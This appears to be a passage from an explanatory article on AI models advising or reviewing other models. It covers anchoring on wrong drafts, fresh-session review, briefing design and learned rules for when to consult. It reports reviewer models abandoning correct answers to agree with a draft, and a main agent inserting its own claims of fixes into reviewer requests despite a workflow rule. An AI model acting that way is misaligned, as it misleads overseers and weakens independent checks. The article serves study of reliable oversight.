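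The experiment used 750 questions from five benchmarks and five reviewers: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-plus. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the drafts. A question counted as solvable for a reviewer if the reviewer got it right without a draft in at least two of three attempts.

The five reviewers had 2,667 such cases in total, and after reading the draft they got 297 (11.1%) wrong. The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi writing database queries. Gong and colleagues checked 82 of these errors in detail, and in 77 (94%) the reviewer had switched to the draft's wrong answer. If the drafts had merely confused the reviewers, they would have given many different wrong answers.

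The 11.1% understates the danger of a wrong draft because it also counts the many questions on which the draft was right. On database queries, 92 of the 150 drafts shown to GPT-4o mini were wrong. It answered 17 of those 92 questions correctly without a draft and 6 with the wrong draft.

The reversed drafts show that the reviewers were following the draft's conclusion. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

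| Questions | Draft hidden | Draft shown | Draft reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, original draft right | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| HotpotQA, original draft wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| MuSiQue, original draft right | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |
| MuSiQue, original draft wrong | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |

In the first row, the reviewer could answer nine out of ten questions from its evidence, and a draft with a corrupted conclusion lowered its score by about a third.

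The rewriting changed some of the reasoning as well as the answer, so Gong and colleagues also tried a smaller edit. They took correct drafts and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it. On the two sets in the table, this made GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek switch to a wrong answer on 11 to 25% of the questions they could solve. It had no clear effect on Kimi, and on database queries it changed only one of 113 answers.

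None of the five reviewers is among today's best models, so a frontier advisor may be harder to mislead. But a better reviewer doesn't necessarily lose fewer correct answers. On database queries, Kimi could solve more questions alone than GPT-4o mini, but it also gave up a larger share of those correct answers. This may be partly because a better reviewer has more correct answers that a weak draft can contradict.

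### How a framing passes from one model to another

Most of these errors were wrong facts or wrong queries, but at least one was a framing error. The question was who the leading lady in *Gone With the Wind* was married to. Alone, DeepSeek answered Laurence Olivier, the husband of the actress Vivien Leigh. After reading a draft with the answer "Rhett Butler", a character in the film, DeepSeek wrote that the question was about the spouse in the film, not in real life, and gave the same answer as the draft. It had changed its reading of the question to one that made the draft's answer right.

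In another case, DeepSeek adopted the draft's answer "for consistency" even after noting that the draft "oddly picks" the wrong one of two film directors. Two annotators read 60 explanations in which DeepSeek or Kimi had given up a right answer and found that nearly all cited the relevant evidence. Asking a reviewer to quote its evidence is therefore a weak safeguard. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help either. On HotpotQA, GPT-5.4 followed wrong drafts in 15% of eligible cases without it and 32% with it, though the changes on that benchmark were not statistically significant.

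### Solving first and then comparing

Common advice for avoiding this problem is to have the reviewer solve the task itself before it sees the draft. Gong and colleagues tested this as one of several controls.

To test whether a second look alone makes models change their answers, researchers had three reviewer models complete the same two-step review with and without a draft. On HotpotQA questions where the draft was wrong, seeing it turned 47 right answers wrong and only 5 wrong answers right.

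They also varied the label on the draft to test whether the reviewers were deferring to a colleague. GPT-4o mini lost 17 of 64 right answers when the wrong draft came from "a teammate", 16 when it came from "an unverified tool" and 18 when it had no label. With no draft, it lost one. It still lost 16 when given an added instruction that the evidence takes precedence over the draft. People in the calorie experiment similarly gained confidence from agreement even though they had read that the agreement was artificial.

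Finally, they had the reviewer answer from the evidence alone, recorded that answer, and only then showed it the draft. On all four question-answering benchmarks, right drafts still helped reviewers and wrong drafts still misled them. The usual problem in the judge-advisor experiments was that people held on to their first answers too firmly, but these models sometimes abandoned a right answer they had already given.

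A related test covered only drafts that another model had flagged as probably wrong. For these, answering first and then reading the draft was no better than never reading it. The differences ranged from 2.7 points worse to 2.9 points better, and all of them could have been due to chance.

If the advisor is told to solve the problem first and then compare answers, its initial answer must also be stored where the advisor can't revise it. Suppose the advisor blames refunds before it reads the first model's transcript and rounding afterwards. The first model should receive both diagnoses, or a program should at least report that they differ, because the initial diagnosis may be the more useful one.

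### What approval is worth after reading the draft

On database queries, GPT-4o mini agreed with right and wrong drafts at about the same rate. When it could see the draft, it answered correctly on 54 of the 58 questions where the draft was right (93%), and it repeated the error in 93% of cases where the draft was wrong. Its approval therefore gave no information about whether the draft was right.

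This is close to a worst case, since the same model wrote the drafts and reviewed them. On HotpotQA, it repeated 61% of the wrong answers and answered correctly on 96% of the questions where the draft was right, so it was about 1.6 times as likely to agree with a right draft as with a wrong one. At that ratio, its agreement would raise confidence in an answer only from 80% to about 86%.

### Starting a fresh session

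A simple way to hide most of the first model's reasoning is to open a fresh session and paste in only the finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 samples with planted errors. The later comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with other developers' models used the same samples and scoring scale, but here Opus was the only reviewer.

| Review by Opus | What it had in view | Score |
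|---|---|---|
| First review, same session | The whole conversation | 27.1 |
| Second review, same session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7 |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the finished work | 23.8 |
| Fresh session | The finished work only | 28.6 |

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song has since excluded one of the three runs of the single same-session review, because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. After this correction, the fresh session still clearly beats a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in the same session could be chance (p = 0.26), and its lead over the fresh session that also saw the request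 just misses significance (p = 0.057).

Even for the result that held, Opus wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and its fresh-session reviews in English, which could have raised or lowered the fresh session's score. The practical conclusion is only that if the first model has already reviewed its work once, a further review should take place in a fresh session.

A fresh session also hides less than it seems to, because the first model's conclusions can still be visible in its work. If the revenue agent has rewritten the script to round correctly, a reviewer who sees only the new script doesn't see the agent's reasoning but still sees a careful solution to a rounding problem.

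The separation can also fail in practice. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, audited nine pieces of their own work done with Claude Code, ranging from a numerical program to books. In their workflow, a separate reviewer checks each document, and the main agent is supposed to tell it only the document's location and the stage of the work. Of the 81 requests to reviewers that survived in the transcripts, the main agent added other text to 39, such as summaries of earlier findings and claims that it had fixed them. In one case, it sent the document to a reviewer it had used before, whose context still held the earlier exchange. By Abdo and Brom's count, the reviewer was independent in a little over half of the recorded calls.

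They studied their own workflow and did not test whether the additional text changed what the reviewers found. The leak happened because the rule about what to send was an instruction to the main agent, which could ignore it, whereas Claude Code itself prevented the reviewer from editing files. A developer who wants a blind advisor should have a program assemble the advisor's input. Anthropic's advisor tool assembles the input automatically, but it includes everything the first model has written. With Rubber Duck, the first model decides what to pass on.

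### The Mayfield fingerprint

Forensic laboratories faced the same design question long before AI developers did. In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag with detonators in a stolen van and sent images of the fingerprints on it to the FBI through Interpol. On 19 March, the FBI's laboratory identified one print as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian man, and Mayfield left detention the next day.

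*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*, by the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (2006), traces how the error survived so many checks. This table draws on two of its chapters, *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* and *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*.

| Who | What they knew | What they did |
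|---|---|---|
| Terry Green, FBI examiner | A computer search had ranked this print fourth of 20 candidates; he had no name | Compared the prints and declared a match |
| John Massey, retired FBI examiner working on contract | Green had declared a match | Compared the prints and verified the match |
| Michael Wieners, unit chief | Green and Massey agreed | Reviewed their results without a complete examination of his own |
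| Another unit chief | Green's written report | Checked its format and required contents |
| Kenneth Moses, expert appointed by the court | The FBI had declared a match | Compared the prints and agreed |

Two more FBI examiners looked at the prints informally. Both noticed differences as well as similarities, but neither had time to finish the comparison. One of them may have mentioned concerns to Green in passing.

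Green had marked seven features of the print from the bag before he ran the search. After the search, he charted 15 features that the print seemed to share with Mayfield's. Ten of these were real resemblances, and examiners later used those ten to identify Daoud. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. Green had not marked them before he saw Mayfield's print, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found little or no support for them in the print from the bag alone. He had apparently read them into a blurred image because he had seen them in a clear one. The office called this circular reasoning. DeepSeek did something similar when it found a reading of the film question that fitted the draft's answer.

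The upper left part of the print didn't match Mayfield at all. Wieners told investigators that the mismatch had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that this part came from a separate touch. He also said that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review.

Investigators disagreed about how much it mattered that the later examiners knew of the match. The FBI convened a panel of seven outside fingerprint experts, which concluded that Green's verdict had "tainted" the examinations by Massey and Wieners. The panel recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. The Inspector General's office did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had biased Massey, who declined to be interviewed, partly because Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to please, had made the same mistake.

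Moses's error is good evidence that the mistake could happen without pressure from colleagues. It is weaker evidence that knowing the verdict did no harm, because Moses knew it too. By his own account, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" when he saw the resemblances. The office accepted that such knowledge could influence a verifier. FBI examiners told it that verifiers hardly ever declined to confirm a match, and Wieners had not had to settle a dispute since 2001, in thousands of identifications. That record might mean that the first examiners were careful or that the verifiers weren't checking much.

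Blind verification might not have prevented Mayfield's misidentification. The computer had searched the prints of more than 47 million people for the closest resemblance, and the two men's prints were unusually similar, so an examiner who didn't know Green's verdict could have made the same mistake. A verifier who receives only pairs that a colleague has matched can also guess the verdict, so a blind procedure has to include some pairs that don't match.

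Not everyone who knows a verdict accepts it. The Spanish police knew the FBI's conclusion and still reported on 13 April that the print was not Mayfield's. Wieners flew to Madrid and explained away each difference the police had found. The FBI had correct advice from a second laboratory and did not act on it.

### A diagnosis in the triage note

Most of the examiners in the Mayfield case compared the same two prints. An advisor with tools also has to decide what to look at, and a suggested answer can influence that choice.

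*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients who had shortness of breath and a previous diagnosis of heart failure. Heart failure can cause shortness of breath, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that doctors need to find quickly. Before a physician saw the patient, a triage nurse wrote down the reason for the visit, and in 4.1% of cases that note included heart failure.

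After adjusting for age, medical history and other recorded differences, Ly and colleagues found that physicians tested 8.8% of patients for an embolism when the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% when it didn't. When the note mentioned heart failure, the patients who were tested waited about 15 minutes longer, and physicians diagnosed fewer embolisms during the visit (0.08% compared with 0.23%). Yet within 30 days about the same share of patients in both groups had received the diagnosis (1.2% and 1.1%), so the mention of heart failure apparently didn't help predict who had a clot.

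The study was observational, so the nurse may have noticed signs that the records don't contain, and patients who blamed their heart when speaking to the nurse may have said the same to the physician. Even then, an early diagnosis by the nurse or the patient seems to have narrowed the search for other causes. Ly and colleagues suggest giving physicians the symptoms instead of a diagnosis. For the revenue report, that would mean telling the advisor that the total is $1,140 too high, and not asking about rounding. If the agent asks which rounding rule to use, the advisor still sees the agent's framing, even if the developer hides the whole transcript.

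### What to hide and what it costs

The developer can give the advisor the first model's working without its conclusion. Gong and colleagues showed that changing little more than the stated answer can mislead some reviewers, which is a reason to remove the answer. The advisor loses little beyond the ability to check whether the conclusion follows from the working. But an agent's working usually reveals the answer. If every message in the transcript is about rounding, the advisor can still tell that the first model blames rounding after the developer deletes the sentence that says so.

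A developer can hide the first model's reasoning and show the advisor only the plan or the finished work, as a fresh session does. This withholds more useful information, because reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can still contain useful findings. When Kimi wrote the drafts for MuSiQue, 22 of its wrong drafts helped GPT-4o mini, and in 86% of these the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. An agent's transcript also contains file contents and test results. The advisor needs these as evidence, and a developer can separate them from the agent's interpretation.

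*Hiding only suspect drafts.* Gong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro flag drafts that were probably wrong, and hid only those from the reviewer. On database queries, where 61% of the drafts were wrong, 92% of the flagged drafts were wrong, and accuracy rose from 40.0% to 46.0%. On a question set where only 13% of the drafts were wrong, 35% of the flagged drafts were wrong, and accuracy fell slightly, from 74.2% to 73.0%. This approach works only if something can already recognise a wrong draft, and framing errors are hard to recognise for the same reasons an advisor is needed.

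One option is to keep one blind solver, an advisor that receives the request and the evidence but none of the first model's conclusions. Of the options here, this protects best against a framing that the first model passes on, but it doesn't protect against one that both models would reach separately. The drawback is that the advisor loses the draft's help when the draft is right. Both effects appear in GPT-4o mini's right answers on the 150 database queries.

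| | Draft hidden | Draft shown |
|---|---|---|
| Draft wrong (92 queries) | 17 | 6 |
| Draft right (58 queries) | 41 | 54 |
| Total | 58 | 60 |

Hiding the drafts gained 11 correct answers and lost 13. The net loss is larger when the first model is right more often. On the set where only 13% of the drafts were wrong, hiding every draft lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 21.8 points.

In those experiments, though, the reviewer's answer was final, so a right draft was lost if the reviewer didn't see it. In a consultation the first model still has its own answer, but the advisor may talk it out of a right one. A blind GPT-4o mini would have given wrong advice on 17 of the 58 queries that the first model had got right, compared with 4 if it had seen the drafts. The harm depends on how well the first model rejects wrong advice. If it adopts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, as in the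 earlier invented example, the blind advisor would produce a net gain of about 7 right answers over 150 queries, and the one that saw the drafts about 3. If the first model adopted right and wrong advice equally often, the blind advisor would produce no net gain. With these counts, the blind advisor helps more than the one that sees the drafts if the first model adopts right advice at least 1.2 times as often as wrong advice.

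A blind solver also can't find a mistake in a plan it hasn't read, so it works better alongside an ordinary review than in place of one. This requires two consultations, but the blind one can be short. For the revenue report, the blind solver would only have to propose a likely cause of the $1,140, not write the fix. A program would store that proposal before any other advisor reads the transcript. If the solver proposes refunds and the agent has diagnosed rounding, the agent can settle the matter by looking up last night's refunds, which would take only one query even if the proposal turned out to be wrong.

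## Giving the advisor the request and the evidence

A developer who hides the first model's conclusions can easily hide too much. An advisor given only the revenue agent's new script can check whether it rounds correctly, but won't see that the owner complained about a total that was $1,140 too high. To detect that an agent is solving the wrong problem, an advisor needs the user's request and a fact that contradicts the agent's framing.

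### What a reviewer misses without the request

Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model is a method for reviewing software designs that deliberately withholds context from the reviewer. One model, the elephant, drafts a design document in a long conversation with a developer. A fresh session, the goldfish, then reviews the document without seeing the conversation. The method comes from Rensin's essay *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering* (2026), and Google has since released software that implements it.

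Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured what the fresh reviewer loses. A model planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents, three of each of these kinds:

- Omitted decisions, which the developer and the drafting model had agreed on but which were missing from the document. One design still required event logging but no longer said to turn off disk writes during tests.
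- Conflicts with requirements that only the conversation stated. In the same design, the developer had asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, and the document said five minutes.
- Defects visible in the document itself, such as a claim that the system emits ten events next to a list of twelve.

Another session wrote a drafting conversation of about 1,800 to 2,400 words for each document. Each conversation included each relevant decision once, among seven or eight other agreements. Claude Opus then reviewed every document in fresh sessions, three times with the conversation and three times without it.

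| Planted defects | Found with the conversation | Found with the document only |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted decisions | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Conflicts with the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% is low partly because Farrag discarded any planted conflict that a reviewer had flagged from the document alone in trial runs, so it mainly confirms that this selection worked. The omitted decisions were not filtered this way, so the difference between 94.8% and 62.4% is more informative. Many omissions leave a gap that a careful reader can notice. For example, someone who hadn't seen the conversation might still ask how the tests avoid writing to disk.

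Further reviews without the conversation found few of the remaining omissions. Farrag looked at 140 cases where two document-only reviews had both missed an omission. A third document-only review found it in 11 of them, and reviews with the conversation found it in 121. Google's software, which reviews the document in five stages, took five times as long as a single document-only review and found 53.9% of the omissions.

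Language models also judged which defects each review had found, so the exact percentages depend on their judgment. In control tests, they recognised 3,362 of 3,384 correct findings and wrongly credited 26 of 2,256 false ones. These errors are too rare to explain the 32-point gap.

A misguided agent's transcript contains the user's request, but surrounds it with reasoning for the wrong diagnosis, which can mislead the advisor. Farrag's conversations stated the right requirements clearly, and nobody in them argued for a mistake, so Farrag's result doesn't mean that an advisor should always read the first model's whole transcript. The record of the developer's decisions was almost certainly what helped the reviewer. On 11 older documents with one known defect each, where the conversation added nothing to the document, the reviewer found three defects with the conversation and four without it.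 Farrag suggests that a short record of decisions might work as well as the full conversation, but did not test one.

A reviewer can find a contradiction inside a document without knowing what the user wanted, but it needs more than the document to tell whether the user wanted something else. The experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, described earlier, seems to count against giving reviewers the request, but its planted errors were all in the finished work. Withholding the original request barely changed GPT-5.4's score (32.3 with the request and 32.1 without it), and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 26.8 to 29.0, though the paper did not test these differences for significance. Reviewers also found the visible defects in Farrag's documents about equally often with and without the conversation.

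### Advisors that lack the sources

With the owner's two totals, an advisor can rule out rounding, but finding the right cause takes further evidence.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) examined what happens to wrong figures as models pass work along a chain. One model extracted figures from company filings, another calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote a report, and a fourth reviewed the report for internal consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the first model's output. In their illustration, Boeing's costs become $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, and the reviewer approves a well-written explanation of a cost increase based on the wrong number.

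They also showed the planted figures to four models that had no access to the filings, before any later model had reworked them. Depending on the model, they caught 71 to 98% of the wrong percentages but only 49 to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. Without the filings, a model can judge only whether a figure is plausible. A large error in a percentage often looks absurd, but $71.2 billion is about as believable as $63.1 billion for a company of Boeing's size.

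GPT-4o, also working without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first model's output and 50.9% in the final report. Singh and Pawar attribute the drop to raw figures being turned into calculations and then into prose, which is harder to check. But some of the errors may have dropped out of the text. In a separate run with a different model, only 65.9% of the planted errors were still present at the third stage.

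In that separate run, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report when there were no checks. A check at the end lowered this only to 58.4%, while the same check after every step lowered it to 16.2%. Singh and Pawar argue that the late check failed because the original claims no longer existed in a form that anyone could verify. That can't be the whole explanation, because the late check had the correct values to compare against. No model came after it to make corrections, so it could hardly have removed many errors even if it had found them all. The comparison is better evidence for checking figures against their source while a model can still correct them than for any limit on what a late reviewer can detect.

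An advisor can also have less information than the model it advises. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained small models to write advice for another model before it starts a task. One of the tests was BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns a question into a database query. The first model was given the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns, but the advisor was given only the question and a short hint about its meaning. The most useful advice would have named the tables and columns to use, but the advisor had to guess them from the question, an inference the first model often got wrong even with the schema.

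The advice raised accuracy on 1,074 questions from 40.0% to 43.1%. Rerunning each question with the strategy that had worked best for it, chosen with knowledge of the right answers, raised accuracy by 11.3 points. The advice turned 72 of the first model's right answers (roughly 17%) into wrong ones, so it must have corrected about 105 of the model's errors (roughly 16%). On the questions that BIRD rates as most challenging, accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

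The same method did much better on WebShop, a simulated online shop. There the request lists the options to choose, such as "size: xx-large", and the advisor only had to turn them into instructions to click the right buttons. It copied the options correctly in all 200 tasks that Koyluoglu checked. The share of perfect purchases rose from 3.8% to 23.2%.

Koyluoglu attributes the difference to whether the advisor's input contained the facts needed for the advice. This is plausible, but the two tasks differ in many other ways, and Koyluoglu did not test a BIRD advisor that could see the schema. Missing facts are also not the only problem. In 94% of a sample of the remaining failures, the advisor's fixed list already included advice that addressed the cause, so either the advisor hadn't picked it or the first model hadn't applied it properly.

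Some useful advice needs no evidence about the particular case. In a third test, an advisor that saw only the question raised a strong financial research agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6%, mostly with general rules. One rule was to say when a company doesn't disclose a figure, instead of leaving it blank or implying that it is zero. Similarly, an advisor that hadn't seen the database could tell the revenue agent to check that a suspected cause is large enough to explain the error, but it couldn't tell the agent where the missing $1,140 is.

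### What changes when the first model writes the briefing

A model that has misunderstood the problem also misjudges which facts are relevant, so having it summarise the request and the evidence for the advisor is the easiest method but an unreliable one. The title of *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes this difficulty well. The revenue agent can't mention refunds in its summary because it never opened the table, and the advisor may not notice that anything is missing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this as a known failure, in which the sender leaves out key information and the receiver fills it in wrongly instead of asking for it.

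A summary can also weaken what it does include. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether a binding restriction, such as a required approval, survives when one agent hands work to another. The restriction survived in all 120 trials when the next agent received it directly. It survived in only 65.8% of trials when the handoff put a plan or deadline first, or left the approval for the next agent to sort out. A weakened restriction could make a forbidden fix look acceptable to an advisor.

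Sending everything avoids these losses but makes the advisor read a lot that it doesn't need. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compared five ways of passing work between agents and found that forwarding the full transcript was an inefficient default. Short summaries were not reliably better, because they can still leave out what the next agent needs, and passing on only the conclusion worked in some set-ups but not others. Length is therefore a poor guide to what a briefing should include. Extra text does not always make the advisor much worse, at least when that text is harmless. Farrag also tried conversations of about 10,000 words on 15 of the documents, and the reviewer still found 92% of the omitted decisions.

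Even a tool's output can pass on a mistake. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), verifiers judged whether the tool output an agent had seen supported its answer. In one case, a user asked how many documents there were from 1920, and the tool reported finding 20. There were two versions of the output, only one of which included a disclosure. When given that version, the verifiers reversed most of their verdicts. An advisor that reads only what the first model's tools returned can therefore share a false premise with that model, even if neither reasons badly.

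### What a good briefing contains

These findings suggest a briefing with four parts, in this order:

1. The user's own words, copied exactly. If the request has changed during the work, the later messages belong here too. A summary such as "the user wants the rounding fixed" would replace the request with the agent's framing of it.

2. Primary evidence, meaning the files, data, error messages and test results themselves instead of the first model's account of them. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) sets a similar rule for models that grade agents' work. The grader may not give credit for an agent's narration or stated intentions, and must inspect the record or the environment to establish what the agent did. The briefing should also list what the first model could have looked at but didn't, because the evidence against a framing may well be there.

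3. Constraints, also in their original wording. These include what the agent may change, what it must leave alone and which approvals it needs.

4. The first model's interpretation, either withheld or marked as a hypothesis. Withholding it is safer. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, reviewers followed wrong drafts about as often when a label called the source unverified, so the word "hypothesis" probably offers little protection. An advisor that has to review a plan must see it, but a program can first store a diagnosis that the advisor made from the other three parts.

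The order is a practical choice that these studies did not test. With this order, a program can send only the first three parts to get a blind opinion, or the whole briefing to get a review.

A program can fill most of the first three parts without help from the first model. It can copy the user's messages and the developer's instructions, attach the files that the first model opened, and list the other files or tables in the same place. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a fixed format for such handoffs, because a program can then check that no part is missing. But the program can't check whether the evidence is sufficient, so a briefing with every part filled in could still leave out a table that the advisor needs.

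### What the two products pass on

Neither Anthropic's advisor tool nor GitHub's Rubber Duck sends a briefing of this kind, and their gaps are in different places.

| Part of the briefing | Anthropic's advisor tool | GitHub's Rubber Duck |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | Always included | Depends on what the first model passes on |
| Primary evidence | Everything the first model's tools returned, and nothing else | What the first model passes on, and any file in the codebase that the advisor opens |
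| Constraints | The developer's instructions and the user's messages | What the first model passes on, and any written in the codebase |
| The first model's interpretation | Included, mixed in with the evidence | Included, because the advisor reviews the first model's plan or work |

Anthropic's tool gives the advisor the request and the constraints unaltered, because a server copies them and the first model can't reword them. But the first model's reasoning always comes with them, so a developer who wants a blind opinion has to call another model separately. The advisor also reads the user's messages, so a developer could try a smaller change there. Anthropic found that the advisor follows instructions much more reliably when they address it directly, and recommends adding a line that begins with "Advisor:" to the user's message to get shorter advice. A developer could use the same kind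 of line to say that the first model's diagnosis is only a hypothesis, but would have to test whether that helps.

Rubber Duck's advisor may not receive the user's original request. GitHub says that a review after writing tests should confirm that the code does what the user originally asked, which the advisor can't do without the request. A user can supply it by starting the review with the "/rubber-duck" command and repeating the original complaint after it. Other products have the same problem. Farrag examined the instructions of seven tools with a review step and found that four direct the reviewer to the code, but only two explicitly give it the original requirements.

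Rubber Duck's advantage is that it can look things up. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) suggests how much this can matter. It compared a verifier that could inspect files and the agent's environment with one that received a prepared snapshot. On one set of tasks their error rates were similar, at 9.2% and 10.3%, probably because the snapshot contained most of the evidence. On another set, where the evidence depended more on what the agent's tools had changed, the verifier with access was wrong 5.3% of the time and the one with the snapshot 21.8%. The two verifiers also differed in design, so access may not explain the whole gap.

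Access helps only if it covers the relevant evidence and the advisor has a reason to look there. Rubber Duck can read the shop's codebase, where it might find the code that records refunds, but last night's refunds are in the database. It might also never search for refunds, because a plan to fix the rounding directs it to the rounding code and the tests. A mention of heart failure in a triage note seems to have had a similar effect on physicians, making them less likely to test for a blood clot. The owner's two totals would give Rubber Duck a reason to look beyond the rounding.

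### Two briefings for the revenue report

A program could assemble the following briefing from what the revenue agent has seen. It leaves out the refunds table, because the agent never opened it.

The advisor receives the owner's message: "Last night's report is too high. It says $18,240, but our accounts show $17,100. Please fix it." It also receives the full text of the report script as it was before the agent changed anything. The advisor is told that the script read 600 rows from the table order_lines last night, that all of its tests pass, and that the agent may edit the script but must not change any order or accounting records. The agent's interpretation is withheld.

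An advisor with no tools can use the totals and the number of order lines to rule out rounding, but not to establish what caused the error. Refunds, cancelled orders, duplicate orders and sales tax are all reasonable guesses. Its best advice would be to find out what the accounts subtract that the script doesn't, which would help the agent much more than a correct answer about rounding rules.

The other version has the same message and constraints, and also withholds the agent's interpretation. Only the evidence is different:

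> The evidence includes the full text of the report script from before the agent changed anything. Last night the script read 600 rows from order_lines, the only table it reads. All its tests pass. The database has four tables, which gained these numbers of new rows yesterday: customers 9, order_lines 600, products 0, refunds 14.

Now the advisor can see that the shop recorded refunds yesterday and that the script ignored them, so it can suggest a specific cause. The list doesn't prove that the 14 refunds add up to $1,140, but the agent can check that with a single query.

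The program that writes this list includes every table, so the refunds table appears even if no one suspects that refunds matter. Attaching only the contents of the refunds table would give the advisor stronger evidence, but someone would first have to suspect that refunds were relevant, and the agent would then have little need for an advisor.

A complete list is practical for a shop whose database has four tables. A large company's database may have thousands, and the relevant one could be as hard to spot in the list as in the database. The program could list only the tables that changed on the night in question, but this might leave out the relevant one. Alternatively, the developer can give the advisor the owner's message and read-only access to the database, so that it can search for the missing $1,140 itself.

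## Deciding when to ask and what to ask

A complete briefing helps only if the first model sends it. Anthropic's tool and Rubber Duck both leave the decision to consult mainly to that model, guided by instructions. This works when the model can notice a gap in its knowledge, but the revenue agent gets no signal that its diagnosis is wrong. It found a real flaw in the script and can fix it, and the tests pass. It may consider which rounding rule to use, but it has no reason to check whether rounding is the problem.

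### Agents rarely doubt a wrong diagnosis

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do with a wrong diagnosis. It adds a confident but mistaken suggestion from the user, such as the wrong cause or the wrong file to edit, to tasks from six benchmarks. The original request stayed in place, so every task remained solvable. The five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, lost up to 46.7% of their original score on a benchmark.

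A language model then labelled the moments when agents went along with the suggestion. In 54 to 89% of these cases, depending on the model, the agent accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it. It expressed doubt first in only 2 to 19%. In failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, agents usually went along almost at once. Runs with a bad suggestion also took about as many turns as runs without one, so monitoring for unusually long runs wouldn't have caught the problem either.

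The user supplied the wrong diagnosis in these tests, and an agent may be more critical of its own ideas. But Wu and colleagues also found that agents sometimes adopted the user's suggestion as their own hypothesis.

### A learned rule for when to consult

If the first model can't be relied on to ask, a separate program can decide for it. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) trained such a program, called ARIA, to choose between consulting and staying silent. The first model was Gemini 3 Flash and the advisor was the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could read the task and the whole transcript but had no tools.

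Advice could enter a run at three kinds of decision point: before the agent's next instruction, when the agent had stalled and was about to make a new plan, and just before it delivered its result. At each one, ARIA reduced the run so far to three facts:

- how far the run had got (the first decision point, the next two, a later one, or the check before delivery)
- what the latest output looked like (no output yet, output without an error, or an error)
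- whether the advisor had already given advice in this run

These combine into 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states. For each state, ARIA kept two averages of how runs turned out, one for when it consulted and one for when it did not. A solved task counted as 1 and an unsolved one as 0, minus a small penalty for every consultation from that point on. On SWE-bench the penalty was about 0.03, so a consultation had to raise the chance of success by about three percentage points to be worthwhile. During training, ARIA sometimes chose at random to try both options. After 150 to 160 practice runs per benchmark, Sowietzki and colleagues froze the averages, and from then on ARIA took whichever option had the higher one.

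None of the 24 states records whether the diagnosis is right. An agent that has fixed the rounding and passed its tests is in the same state as one that has correctly subtracted the refunds. ARIA can therefore learn only at which stages advice tends to help, and can't detect a framing error.

The table gives the share of tasks solved on three benchmarks and the cost of one pass through the test tasks. The τ²-bench tasks simulate customer service for a telecoms company. All the consulting methods could consult up to four times per task, except the one that consulted only at the start.

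| When the agent got advice | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% ($11.48) | 21.3% ($9.76) | 72.5% ($5.07) |
| Only at the first decision point | 24.0% ($10.90) | 24.0% ($11.34) | 70.0% ($5.69) |
| When the model coordinating the work chose to ask | 29.3% ($15.77) | 30.0% ($18.47) | 87.5% ($6.16) |
| At random points | 28.0% ($17.33) | 30.7% ($22.25) | 85.8% ($8.24) |
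| At every point until the limit | 34.0% ($21.39) | 35.3% ($27.94) | 87.5% ($9.01) |
| By fixed rules (start, end and stalls) | 41.3% ($21.50) | 34.7% ($27.47) | 83.3% ($7.13) |
| When ARIA chose | 48.0% ($22.09) | 34.7% ($24.93) | 93.3% ($7.77) |
| Stronger model does the whole task | 62.0% ($45.90) | 51.3% ($60.99) | 98.3% ($22.50) |

ARIA closed 68%, 44% and 81% of the gap between the two models, at less than half the stronger model's cost. Timing clearly mattered on SWE-bench, where random consultation was nearly as frequent (2.5 consultations per task, compared with ARIA's 2.8) but had a solve rate 20 points lower. On Terminal-Bench, ARIA did no better than the fixed rules, and its lead over random consultation was within the variation between runs.

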